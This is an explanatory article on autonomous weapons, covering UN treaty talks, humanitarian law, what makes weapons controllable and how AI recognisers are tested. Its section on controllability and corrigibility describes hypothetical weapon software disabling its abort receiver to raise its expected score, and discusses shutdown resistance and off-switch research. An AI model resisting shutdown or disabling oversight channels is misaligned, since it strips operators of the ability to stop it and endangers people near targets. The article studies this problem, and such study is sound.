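# Autonomous weapons and the requirement that weapons be controllable

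## What autonomous weapons are and what rules already govern them

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that can identify, select and apply force to targets without intervention by a human operator. A person still activates the weapon and normally sets where it may operate and what kind of object it may attack. Sensors and software then determine the particular target, so the person may not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when and where. Campaigners call these systems "killer robots", and treaty texts call them lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The oldest entered service around 1980, and not all autonomous weapons use artificial intelligence.

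No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. They are held in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which decides by consensus. In November 2026, the member states gave the group two more years but did not agree to negotiate binding rules, according to the Turkish news outlet Anews. In the meantime, international humanitarian law (IHL), the general law of armed conflict, applies. Even Russia, which opposes new rules, told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that IHL applies in full, according to the machine transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

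### The functions that define the weapon

The definitions in use are similar. The US Department of Defense counts a weapon as autonomous if, "once activated", it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes IHL, uses nearly the same words, as the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets on the basis of sensor processing instead of human input. Under these definitions, a drone that flies itself home is not an autonomous weapon if a person chooses its targets and fires its missiles.

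An autonomous weapon "selects" a target by comparing what its sensors detect with a target profile, a pattern such as a radar signal that people have loaded beforehand, and it attacks if the two match. Sari compares this with NATO's targeting process, in which political leaders decide which classes of target may be attacked, analysts build a file on each candidate, reviewers check that attacking it is lawful, and commanders rank and approve the targets. Just before firing, the crew confirms that the object in front of them is the approved one. Weapons can perform the end of this process, but no deployed weapon performs all of it. Sari does not expect one to do so soon, because a munition has far less computing power and information than a headquarters.

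A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition because its operator makes the targeting decisions. A homing missile is harder to classify. When a crew fires the American AGM-88 HARM at an enemy radar they have already identified, the missile uses the radar's emissions to improve its aim but does not choose the target. Sari observes that the missile comes closer to being an autonomous weapon if the crew instead lets its seeker select any radar of a certain class within a search area.

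Targeting software is distinct from autonomous weapons. Israel's Habsora system reportedly cross-references telephone, imagery and location data to suggest targets, and the American Project Maven marks objects in video and satellite images for analysts. Both can influence who is killed, but neither applies force, and at least one human decision comes between the output and the strike. The distinction matters legally because the rules on weapons apply directly to autonomous weapons.

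### Four kinds of system

The longest-serving example is close-in ship defence. The US Navy's Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that more than twenty other states have adopted. It searches for incoming threats, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and assesses whether it has hit, without operator input during the engagement. It targets missiles and aircraft, and civilians are mostly absent where it operates.

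Israel Aerospace Industries' Harpy is a loitering munition, an explosive drone that circles over an area until it finds a target. It searches a predefined zone for radar emissions, compares them with a library of hostile signatures and dives on a match without further human confirmation. The HARM missile also destroys radars, but a person selects the specific radar it attacks, whereas the Harpy's operator selects only the type of radar and the search area.

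Drones with automatic terminal guidance are usually not classed as autonomous weapons, because a person still chooses the target. The operator of an American Switchblade picks a target on a video feed, and the munition then tracks it and steers into it. This helps most in the last stretch of flight, where jamming or terrain may cut the radio link. Software that could find a new target after losing the first would change the classification, even though the drone would look the same or nearly the same.

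Mines are the oldest weapons that attack with nobody present. Sari places ordinary mines outside the definition because they react to whatever comes near without comparing it to anything, and many states in the GGE prefer to leave mines to the CCW's existing mine protocol. Both reasons fit some sensor-triggered mines poorly. The US Navy's Mark 60 CAPTOR, a Cold War sea mine, discriminated between targets, using acoustic sensors to detect submarines before releasing a homing torpedo at them. The mine protocol doesn't cover its use at sea because it applies to mines used on land.

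Military writers often sort such systems by the human's role. With a person "in the loop", the system fires only after that person approves the attack. With a person "on the loop", the system attacks by itself, but someone watches and can stop it. "Out of the loop" means that nobody intervenes after activation. These labels describe the operator's role but not the time, information and means the operator has. Someone who approves a machine's suggestion after a few seconds, with nothing to check it against, is still in the loop, and Sari notes that some targeting tools may reduce the operator's part to confirmation. A Phalanx crew is on the loop even when an anti-ship missile is seconds away. An out-of-the-loop weapon may be tightly confined if its users limit it to ten minutes over open sea. A jammed data link can also change which label applies to a system in mid-flight.

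### What is documented about use

The most frequently cited case comes from Libya. In a March 2021 report to the Security Council, the United Nations Panel of Experts on Libya described the use of Turkish-made Kargu-2 loitering munitions against retreating forces in March 2020 and said the weapon had a true "fire, forget and find" capability. That phrase describes what the munition can do, but not how it operated in a given strike. Sari, who quotes the passage, adds that even taken at face value, it does not show that the Kargu-2 carried out the earlier stages of target selection on board. Many accounts treat the episode as the first autonomous attack on people, but it remains an allegation that a Kargu-2 chose and attacked a person without human approval.

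Reports on Ukraine leave a similar gap. A March 2026 Reuters story carried by bdnews24 (2026) described mounting concern over "AI-assisted semi-autonomous weapons" in Ukraine and several other wars. The Pentagon defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected, which would put these systems outside the definition of an autonomous weapon, though Reuters may be using the term more loosely. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) refers to growing reports of autonomous weapons already on the battlefield but names no system or attack. A photo caption in Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* makes the opposite claim, that battlefield robots in Ukraine remain firmly under human control, but offers just as little support.

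Anews notes that public information often does not establish how far people took part in individual attacks. Footage rarely helps, because a drone hitting a vehicle looks the same whether a pilot picked the vehicle and the software held the lock, or the software found the vehicle itself. These reports are evidence that AI-assisted weapons were used in Ukraine in 2025–2026, but they neither establish nor rule out that any of those weapons selected its own targets.

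### The dispute over the definition

Nobody in the GGE disputes that an autonomous weapon must be able to engage a target, but there is disagreement about the steps before that. In 2015 the ICRC defined "select" broadly enough to include searching, detecting, identifying and tracking. In 2018 the United Kingdom distinguished detecting from selecting. It suggested that a system like Phalanx can detect a target from parameters its controller has set, but cannot both detect and select one by its own reasoning. On that view Phalanx, a gun that has engaged missiles automatically for decades, would presumably not count as an autonomous weapon.

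By September 2025 the draft of the GGE's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, required only that a system "select and engage". Some delegations wanted "identify" back as a separate function, but Varella (2025) reports in *Make It or Break It*, an account for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, that they meant different things by it. Some meant developing the target profile itself, while others meant recognising an object in the field that matches a profile. Because a system must perform every function on the list to qualify, each added function can only shrink the set of weapons covered, and the first reading would shrink it drastically. It would exclude the Harpy, for example, which does not develop its own library of signatures. The ICRC warned that this reading would exclude many autonomous weapons.

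The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) restored "identify" and added a safeguard under which a system still meets the definition even though an operator has set the parameters of its targets. A sentence introduced in March 2026 then narrowed the definition. In the June draft, it excluded cases where the people planning or carrying out an attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". At the final session, Ireland called this a loophole, arguing that an operator's assessment of a target loses value the longer the system runs and the farther it travels. The chair proposed adding "specific" before "group of targets". Bangladesh preferred "group of specific targets", so that people would have to choose each member of the group. The exchange appears in the machine transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts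 on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

In den Bosch replied in September 2026 by setting out the understandings on which the group had worked, according to an unofficial United Nations transcript. He explained that a specific group is one that the attackers themselves have determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. The exclusion does not apply when the system finds its own targets within a class of objects. He also said that the characterisation depends on what a system can do, not on its intended purpose or primary function. The group had considered wording based on purpose or function but had not adopted it.

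The capability test makes sense as a guard against evasion, since a manufacturer could market a weapon as an aid to human gunners but leave in its software a mode that fires without them. The test also covers defensive systems whose crews seldom use their automatic mode. Varella reports that France and others had already addressed this concern in 2025, pointing out that including a weapon in the definition does not prohibit it.

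A harder problem is that the definition's main test concerns what a weapon can do, while the exclusion concerns how people use it on a given occasion. When a crew sends a Harpy-like munition against one known radar, the munition can choose a target but is not choosing one. In den Bosch asked states to read the two sentences together and consistently, which hardly settles that case. The definition is a working one, and Türkiye put on record that it considers it descriptive and without prejudice to later understandings.

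States argued longer over the word "lethal". China, Russia, the United States and others insist on it because it is in the group's mandate. Brazil, Norway, Switzerland and others reply that IHL does not distinguish between weapons by lethality. As a compromise, the December draft keeps the word but still covers a system when a particular use only injures people or destroys objects.

### A hypothetical radar-hunting munition

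A hypothetical munition, similar in principle to the Harpy, illustrates the legal duties. An officer launches it to search 100 square kilometres for mobile air-defence radars for up to 60 minutes. It carries a receiver and a library of radar signals, and it attacks a radar whose signal matches one in the library. An operator can follow the search and call off an attack over a data link, but the enemy may jam the link, so the designers must decide in advance whether the munition then continues its mission or aborts it.

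It falls within the GGE's definition because the officer chose a class of target and an area but not a particular radar. The search area is the size of a square ten kilometres on each side, and a truck-mounted radar moving at 30 kilometres an hour could cross it in twenty minutes. The officer's information from launch may therefore be badly out of date before the hour ends.

### The duties that already apply

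Three duties under IHL govern every attack, whatever the weapon. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) sets them out. Some states, including Türkiye and the United States, have not joined the protocol, and customary law binds them only where a rule has become general practice accepted as law. The ICRC's study of customary law includes the duty to verify targets. However, Türkiye declared in September 2026 that it accepted the GGE's text without acknowledging its formulations as settled custom.

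Distinction requires attackers to attack only combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. An air-defence radar qualifies by nature, so a match with its signal is fairly good evidence that the target is lawful. A pickup truck qualifies only if fighters are using it or intend to, which a sensor cannot determine from its shape. It is even harder to identify which people are lawful targets, because a soldier who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight is no longer one but may look much the same to a sensor as a soldier who is still fighting. The main risk for the hypothetical munition is a false match, for example with a civilian radar that emits a similar signal.

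Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The test is what the attacker could expect beforehand, not the final toll. Both the expected harm and the military advantage depend on where and when the attack happens. The same radar may stand on an empty hillside at noon and beside a block of flats half an hour later, and a receiver tuned to radar signals cannot detect who is nearby. The officer can estimate the likely harm across the whole search area, but cannot weigh the harm around a particular target until its position is known.

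Precautions are the steps attackers must take to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, and choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm. They must also call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive, and warn civilians when circumstances permit.

Lawyers disagree about when someone using an autonomous weapon must finish verifying that the target is a military objective. As Sari reads the ICRC's position, the operator must do so before launch, and nobody may delegate a legal assessment to a machine. Sari argues that this cannot work when the weapon finds the target, because verification concerns the actual object under attack. The duty therefore continues until someone or something has identified that object. The proportionality assessment must also wait until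 then, because the rule applies only to attacks on military objectives.

Under the ICRC's approach, the officer would have to be able to vouch, before launch, for every radar the munition might hit during the hour. This favours small areas, short searches and targets that are military by nature. Sari's approach leaves some of the checking until after launch, to be done by an operator on the data link or by the software. If the enemy jams the link and the munition carries on, the software has to do that checking alone.

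## What makes a weapon controllable

A weapon is controllable if its users can anticipate its effects, bound them and stop them in time, under the conditions in which they actually use it. It helps to examine these abilities separately, because users may have one without another. If the enemy jams the data link to a radar-hunting munition, for example, the officer who launched it can no longer call off an attack. Some of the officer's earlier decisions still apply, because the munition stores its signal library, search area and time limit on board, so its effects may still be bounded.

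No treaty on autonomous weapons contains this test, but the drafts contain something close to it. The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS would prohibit using an autonomous weapon if its users cannot anticipate and limit its effects as IHL requires. It also called for states to restrict the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements, and to ensure timely deactivation "and/or" a self-destruct or similar mechanism. According to a United Nations machine transcript, in den Bosch said in September 2026 that the risk measures in the final text are based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. Russia said at the same meeting that states should choose the specific forms of control themselves.

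### The engineering of limits and aborts

To anticipate what a weapon will attack, an officer first needs to know its target profile, the description it uses to recognize targets. A radar-hunting munition might store each enemy radar as a set of measurements, such as signal frequency and the interval between pulses, with a tolerance for each. A wide tolerance also matches civilian radars with similar signals, while a narrow one misses enemy radars whose crews have changed their settings. Either way, the officer can know before launch what kind of signal will make the munition dive.

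*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), a joint report by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the ICRC, points out that even fixed "if x happens, do y" software is hard to predict in use, because the consequences depend on the surroundings at the moment of attack. If the software keeps learning after launch, the rule itself may change. *Target profiles* (2020), a paper by the British disarmament group Article 36, calls for a ban on systems that could change the conditions under which they apply force. Engineers can meet that demand by freezing the software before launch.

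Geofences and timers limit where and when a weapon can attack. A geofence is a boundary stored in the weapon's software, which compares the weapon's estimated position with the boundary and blocks attacks outside it. The fence is only as accurate as the position estimate, and an enemy who jams the data link may jam satellite navigation too. Suppose the munition's estimate could be wrong by up to two kilometres in any direction. To ensure that the munition stays inside the officer's ten-kilometre square, the software must move the boundary in by two kilometres on every side. That leaves a six-kilometre square, or 36 of the original 100 square kilometres.

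A timer is more robust because a clock needs no outside signal, and fuel sets a physical limit that no software fault can extend. A munition with one warhead can make only one engagement, whereas a gun needs a counter or a small supply of ammunition to limit its engagements. None of these devices protects the people around a target. If a warhead explodes just inside the fence, some fragments will land outside.

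Stopping a weapon usually depends on an abort link, which carries information to the operator and a command back. Engineers must design the weapon to authenticate the command, so that the enemy cannot send a false one, and to respond safely, such as by climbing away or crashing on empty ground. They must also decide what the weapon does if it loses the link. If it aborts, jamming cannot leave it attacking without control, but anyone with a jammer can defeat it. If it continues, it is more useful to the officer, but nobody can stop it while the link is down.

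The December draft also mentions three mechanisms that need no link. Self-destruction blows the weapon up, self-neutralisation makes it inoperable, and self-deactivation happens when an essential component such as a battery runs out. All three keep a lost weapon from staying dangerous. The draft's "and/or" treats them as an alternative to intervention over a link, but the two serve different purposes, because a self-destruct timer runs on schedule whether or not anyone has noticed a bus beside the target.

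### How controllability differs from neighbouring ideas

A reliable weapon consistently does what its designers built it to do. A contact mine that explodes every time something touches it is highly reliable, but the people who laid it do not know who will touch it. A missile whose motor fails on one launch in five is unreliable, yet its crew may be able to predict, confine and abort the flights that do begin. The type of failure also matters. The ICRC position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) stresses reliability in selecting a target and accuracy in striking it, because errors in either direct force at the wrong object.

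Explainability means that people can say why a system produced a particular output. Engineers could explain every part of the German V-1 flying bomb of 1944, which steered by gyroscope and measured distance with a small propeller, but it could not reliably hit anything much smaller than a city. A ship's gun might classify incoming objects with a neural network that nobody can interpret, yet its crew could still control it by letting it fire only at fast objects over empty sea and keeping a switch to turn it off.

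The ICRC would object to that gun if the network left its users unable to "understand, predict or explain" the output, a situation the ICRC compares to blind firing. But if separate, simple software enforces the minimum speed, a crew can have good grounds to predict that the gun will fire only at fast objects, even if they can't explain each classification. The ICRC's objection is much stronger in a town, where many harmless objects would fall within any workable limits.

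The GGE's summer 2026 draft listed predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability (the ability to reconstruct what a system did) as separate requirements. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep them. The version that states adopted in September mentions none of the four, according to Human Rights Watch.

A more autonomous weapon is not always less controllable. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) describes a hypothetical arrow with automatic stabilisers that return it to the path a person has programmed. Nobody controls the arrow in flight, but it still does what the person intended. Japan's balloon bombs of 1944–45 could not select targets. They drifted across the Pacific on the wind, and the people who released them could not predict where they would land or call them back.

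Controllability also differs from actual human control, which is how people use the means of control they have. A crew may leave a working abort switch unattended or trust the machine too readily, and an attentive operator may keep pressing abort while a jammer blocks the signal.

### The control engineer's definition

In control engineering, controllability has a precise and much narrower meaning. A system is controllable if its inputs can drive it from any starting state to any chosen state in a finite time. The state is the list of numbers that describes the system, such as its position and speed. For a linear system, engineers write

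dx/dt = Ax + Bu

where x is a state made up of n numbers and u stands for the inputs. The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, and B describes how the inputs act on it. Around 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman showed that such a system is controllable exactly when the matrix

[B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B]

has rank n. This means that the inputs can reach every independent direction in which the state can vary, either directly or through the system's own motion.

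A vehicle that moves in a straight line, with position and speed as its state and acceleration as its only input, is controllable. B is (0, 1) because acceleration changes the speed directly, and AB is (1, 0) because speed then changes the position. These two columns are independent, so the rank is two, which equals n.

A munition can pass this test and still not be a controllable weapon. Kalman's condition requires that suitable inputs exist, but an onboard computer may supply all of them without any person deciding on them. The condition also assumes inputs of any size, so it doesn't show whether real wings could turn the munition away in the last hundred metres. More fundamentally, the state describes only the munition, and the harm it does also depends on who is near the target. If we add the position of a civilian bus to the example as a third number, the rank stays at two, because no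 steering command moves the bus. A bullet fails Kalman's test completely because it has no inputs after it leaves the muzzle, yet the shooter can foresee most of its effects.

### Controllability and corrigibility in AI research

AI researchers use "controllability" more loosely, to mean people's ability to keep a capable system's behaviour within limits they choose. "Corrigibility" is more specific. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Corrigibility* (2015), called a system corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it or shut it down, even when its goals give it a reason to resist.

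A weapon's software can resist being stopped because doing so raises its expected score. Suppose the planning software assigns a score of 1 to destroying a radar and 0 to an aborted mission, and estimates a 30 per cent chance that the operator will press stop. Leaving the abort receiver on has an expected score of 0.7, and disabling it has an expected score of 1. If the software always takes the action with the highest expected score, and disabling the receiver is among its options, it will disable the receiver. Soares and colleagues examined a remedy that compensates the system for a shutdown, so that being stopped also scores 1. This removes the incentive to disable the receiver but gives the software no incentive to keep it working.

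Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried another approach in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Their system is uncertain about what people want, so when someone presses its off switch, it treats this as evidence that its planned action would be harmful. Leaving the switch enabled therefore raises the system's expected score, although this incentive weakens if people often press the switch by mistake.

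*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) applies the problem to weapons, warning that they may resist shutdown commands and concluding that people cannot reliably control them. That conclusion is too broad for the weapons now in service. The ICRC notes that, mines aside, almost all of them have a human supervisor who can intervene in real time. A seeker that only compares signals with a library cannot plan a way around its abort receiver. The warning applies more to a weapon whose software plans its own route towards a mission goal. Engineers could put the abort in a separate circuit that the planner cannot alter, but the planner might still choose a route behind a hill, where the abort signal does not reach.

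Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) argues more generally that people cannot fully control advanced AI. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, draws on impossibility results from several fields, including distributed computing. He also describes a paradox in which a system given the order "disobey" violates it whatever it does. In another example, a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop. A car under the passenger's explicit control stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. If the car waits for a safe place, it behaves better, but its judgement has partly replaced the passenger's.

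One reply is that a machine doesn't need to be able to obey every possible sentence. The paradox does not affect an abort channel that accepts a single command. Impossibility theorems about software also tend to rule out only methods that would work for every program. An engineer needs assurance about one program, and can design it to be easy to check. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro take this approach in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), proposing AI systems that come with mathematical proofs of chosen properties.

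A defender of Yampolskiy can answer that a proof covers only a model of the world, and a very capable system might exploit whatever the model leaves out. Much simpler weapons already have a version of this problem. Even if engineers proved that the code for a weapon's geofence was correct, an enemy could still feed it a false position.

### The time an abort needs

An operator can abort an attack only if

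d / v > link delay + recognition time + decision time + actuation time

where d is the weapon's distance from impact and v is its speed. The link delay includes both the picture coming to the operator and the command going back. Recognition is the time the operator takes to notice that something is wrong, and actuation is the time the weapon takes to respond.

A munition that dives from 1,500 metres away at 50 metres per second takes 30 seconds to hit. Suppose, for illustration, that the link takes 1 second, recognition 5, decision 4 and actuation 2, for a total of 12 seconds. If a problem is visible at the start of the dive, the operator can intervene with 18 seconds to spare. But the munition covers 600 metres in 12 seconds, so the operator cannot respond in time to anything that first becomes visible when it is within 600 metres of the target. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels nearly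 170 metres in that time, so it could enter an empty street after the last chance to intervene and be there when the munition hits.

An incoming missile 10 kilometres away, travelling at 1,000 metres per second, will hit a ship in 10 seconds. The weapon to be controlled here is the ship's gun, which needs some of those seconds to hit the missile. With the same 12-second chain, the missile arrives before anyone can approve firing. If the gun instead fires unless someone vetoes it, the veto comes too late to stop it. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) describes a hypothetical weapon of this second kind, whose operator can override it but has very little time to do so, and examines when she can actually use that power. She needs both enough time and enough information to judge what she sees.

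Designers can influence how much time a person has to decide. An airliner flying at 250 metres per second takes 40 seconds to cover 10 kilometres, so an air-defence crew could restrict automatic fire to objects too fast for a person to assess, and make the decisions about slower ones themselves. Attackers have more freedom than defenders because they often set the pace. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, an article on an Australian military education site, suggests that forces may need to design and use autonomous systems at human speed. A munition that circled once more before diving would give its operator more time to decide, but it would also give the target radar's crew more time to switch the radar off or move it.

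### Five weapons compared

A rifle bullet travelling at 800 metres per second reaches a target 300 metres away in less than half a second. The shooter cannot stop it, but has just seen the target, and very little can change before the bullet arrives. Its effects are fairly predictable and narrow, although a bullet that misses can travel for kilometres. Being unable to stop a weapon matters more when more can change between the last human judgement and the impact.

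Circumstances have far more time to change during a cruise missile's flight. At 250 metres per second, the missile takes about 67 minutes to fly 1,000 kilometres, longer than the radar-hunting munition's entire search. Its users can still predict and limit its effects well if planners chose a particular building and studied its surroundings. Controllers can redirect later versions of the American Tomahawk in flight through a satellite link. The United States also fired earlier versions that had no such link, so it evidently did not consider recall essential for every long flight.

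A drifting contact mine fails all three conditions. A current of two kilometres per hour, if it holds, carries the mine more than 1,400 kilometres in a month, and the mine explodes against any ship it touches, whether a trawler or a warship. A timer helps considerably. A 1907 Hague convention requires unanchored contact mines to become harmless within an hour of leaving their layer's control. In that hour the same current carries the mine only two kilometres, so a crew that has checked the water for other ships can anticipate roughly what it might hit. Unlike Sari, the ICRC counts mines as autonomous weapons, though "unsophisticated" ones.

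If its link is jammed, the radar-hunting munition still has its signal library and clock, but its geofence may become less accurate. Its users can still be fairly confident that the target is military, because an air-defence radar is unlikely to become civilian within the hour. The ICRC contrasts this with a bus that carries soldiers for a time but returns to purely civilian use before the strike. However, the people near a radar can change as quickly as the passengers on a bus, so the same munition could be reasonably controllable over an uninhabited plateau but uncontrollable over a town.

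The drones in a swarm exchange messages and adjust to one another, which can produce group behaviour that nobody programmed into any single drone. The ICRC argues that commanders could predict this emergent behaviour only as a set of probabilities, and doubts that they could then direct the swarm or limit its effects. It concludes that such swarms, if they rely on machine learning, would probably be indiscriminate by nature. Probabilities alone cannot justify that conclusion, since artillery shells also scatter around their aim point. But gunners have measured that scatter and the enemy can do little to alter it, whereas a swarm's behaviour may depend heavily on what the enemy does.

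Some limits apply even to a swarm. Fifty drones with one warhead each can make at most fifty engagements, and each drone can have its own geofence and timer. But the swarm can still behave unexpectedly within those limits. If jamming splits it in two, each half might take over the other half's targets, so that two warheads arrive where the officer expected one and the estimate of civilian harm is wrong.

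Stopping a swarm is harder than stopping a single munition. If each of fifty drones independently has a 99 per cent chance of receiving an abort command, the chance that all of them receive it is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 per cent. Repeating the command helps against random losses but does little if a hill or a jammer blocks the same drones every time.

### Whether limits set before launch can replace stopping

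Some writers and governments think that people can exercise enough control in advance. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes that people write "advance control directives" before they deploy an autonomous system, as a basis for responsibility for what it does. Türkiye told the GGE that references to control should not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use, according to a United Nations machine transcript. The bullet and the early Tomahawk support this position up to a point. An abort link's transmissions may also reveal the operator's position, and the link gives hackers a way in.

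SIPRI doubts that limits on the weapon alone can be enough in most of today's fighting. It concludes that users seem to need to supervise the weapon in real time and be able to deactivate it, except in the most static and predictable environments. Grounded Curiosity also rejects the idea that earlier human input can replace control while the weapon is in use.

SIPRI leaves open an exception that can be stated fairly exactly: limits can replace an abort link if no one the weapon might wrongly harm can reach the danger area before the weapon expires. Suppose a ship's crew has confirmed that no other vessels are within 10 kilometres of a search area, and civilian vessels in the region travel at no more than 40 kilometres per hour. The nearest vessel would need at least 15 minutes to arrive, so a ten-minute search would leave a margin even without an abort link. In a town, someone behind a door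 ten metres from the target could walk there in about seven seconds, which is too short for any useful search.

This dependence on place makes it risky to add up a weapon's strengths and weaknesses. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) scores human control over cyber weapons as a weighted sum, with weights of 0.25 each for understanding and prediction, 0.30 for override, and 0.10 each for time and audit. A weapon with no abort path scores 0 on override but can still total 0.70 with full marks on everything else. A weapon whose abort channel may be unavailable in operation gets half marks on override and can reach 0.85. The paper presents the weights as illustrative and reports finding no published study to base them on. A high total could still be reassuring for a weapon used over empty sea, but the missing abort might be all that matters in the town.

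Software on the weapon could stop some attacks when the operator cannot. SIPRI describes some experts who expect better technology to reduce how much control users need during an attack. A camera that made the radar-hunting munition turn away from any radar with people beside it would probably save lives, even with the link jammed. But it would still be a limit fixed before launch, because its designers would have to decide in advance what it should detect. If a ceasefire began twenty minutes into the flight and the camera detected no people beside the radar, the munition would still attack.

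## What testing can show about an AI weapon's behaviour

A munition can use a camera to steer away from bystanders only if its software recognises people. Engineers usually build such software by training it on examples, then test it to estimate how often it makes mistakes. The estimate holds for the test conditions. It is much harder to know how the software will behave on a battlefield, where the surroundings differ and the enemy has good reason to mislead it.

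### How a learned recogniser works

*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of radar methods, divides automatic target recognition into two stages. Detection finds the parts of a large image that may contain a target, and classification assigns each part to a category. The usual tool is a neural network, a chain of simple calculations with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with the correct labels for thousands of images and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. The trained network then gives each new image a score for every category. If the score for "air-defence radar" exceeds a threshold engineers have set, the weapon treats the object as a target. A lower threshold catches more radars but also produces more false alarms.

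An engineer can read every entry in a library of radar signals but can't check a neural network the same way, because no single parameter stands for an antenna or a turret. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, a technical report on testing obstacle detection for trains, Wiesbrock (2026) points out that when a network mistakes a cat for a dog, nobody can find the faulty line of code and correct it. Testers can only estimate how often such errors occur.

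Nobody can list an AI weapon's errors in advance, because training rewards any pattern that separates the labelled images, including ones the engineers never noticed. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle that brakes whenever its camera picks up a certain shade of red, even if there is no stop sign. It would pass every test in which only the stop signs were red.

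Researchers have found a similar shortcut in military data. Synthetic aperture radar builds an image of the ground from echoes collected along an aircraft's path. MSTAR, a public set of such images showing ten types of military vehicle, has been the standard test for recognition systems for more than 25 years. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a network that classified 99.1 per cent of the test images correctly. Shaya then blanked out the centre of every image, including the vehicle, and retrained the network on the thin frame of ground that remained. It still classified 73.3 per cent correctly, against 10 per cent for guessing. A network that saw only the vehicle and its immediate surroundings scored 98.5 per cent, so a score of 99 per cent does not show whether a network relies on the centre of the image or the ground at its edges.

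### How many trials a low failure rate takes

Suppose a weapon fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If testers see no failures, they can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any p for which that chance is below 5 per cent. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers therefore need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 47,000 in all. A weapon with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure.

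Live firings fall far short of these numbers. The US Navy's AGM-88G is a new, longer-range relative of the HARM radar-hunting missile. In fiscal year 2025 the Navy successfully completed one of three test firings, according to the entry *Advanced Anti-Radiation Guided Missile* by DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing. Range safety staff terminated one of the other two missiles after release, according to TWZ's *Navy Still Pushing To Field New AARGM-ER Radar-Busting Missile This Year* (2026). The Navy fired the missile again in January 2026, this time without satellite navigation, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy and Northrop Grumman Conduct New AARGM-ER Live-Fire Test* (2026). Even if all three firings in fiscal year 2025 had succeeded, they would have shown only that the failure rate was below 63 per cent.

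Those firings test a whole missile. Running recorded sensor data through the recogniser tests it alone, and is far cheaper. It is easy to collect 30,000 images but harder to get 30,000 independent trials. Shaya notes that images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates. If the 30,000 images come from ten flights, they are closer to ten trials of anything that stays constant during a flight, such as the season or the terrain.

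Simulation can widen the range of situations tested. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says live testing across all combat scenarios is "simply not feasible" and calls for testers to check simulations continuously against physical tests. A simulated trial is weaker evidence than a real one, though nobody knows by how much. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025), a paper on self-driving cars, found no rigorous method for converting a simulator's lack of realism into a measure of risk.

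The demand for 30,000 trials rests on the 3/n rule, which statisticians criticise for ignoring everything people knew before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent that caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. By the rule, this shows only that the risk is below 1.8 per cent. But doctors knew that the older agent harmed 0.15 per cent of patients, and if they expected the new one to be broadly similar, the bound falls to 0.11 per cent. A manufacturer could use the record of an earlier missile in the same way. This is reasonable for a rocket motor that has hardly changed, but much less so for a recogniser that engineers have retrained, because retraining can alter every parameter.

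### Why the mix of objects matters

A single accuracy figure also depends on the mix of test cases. Wiesbrock imagines software that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94 per cent, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86 per cent. Both have measured correctly, but their results differ from the software's accuracy on the actual ratio of dogs to cats in Germany, which is 90.7 per cent.

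A weapon usually faces a far more lopsided mix, because most objects in its search area are not targets. Suppose engineers give the radar-hunting munition an imaging sensor so that it can also find radars that have stopped transmitting. Its search area of 100 square kilometres contains 1,000 candidate objects, of which 10 are air-defence radars and 990 are other objects such as trucks and tractors. The recogniser detects 95 per cent of the radars and mistakes 1 per cent of the other objects for radars. If it examines every object, it nominates on average 9.5 radars and 9.9 other objects as targets, so slightly more than half of its nominations are wrong.

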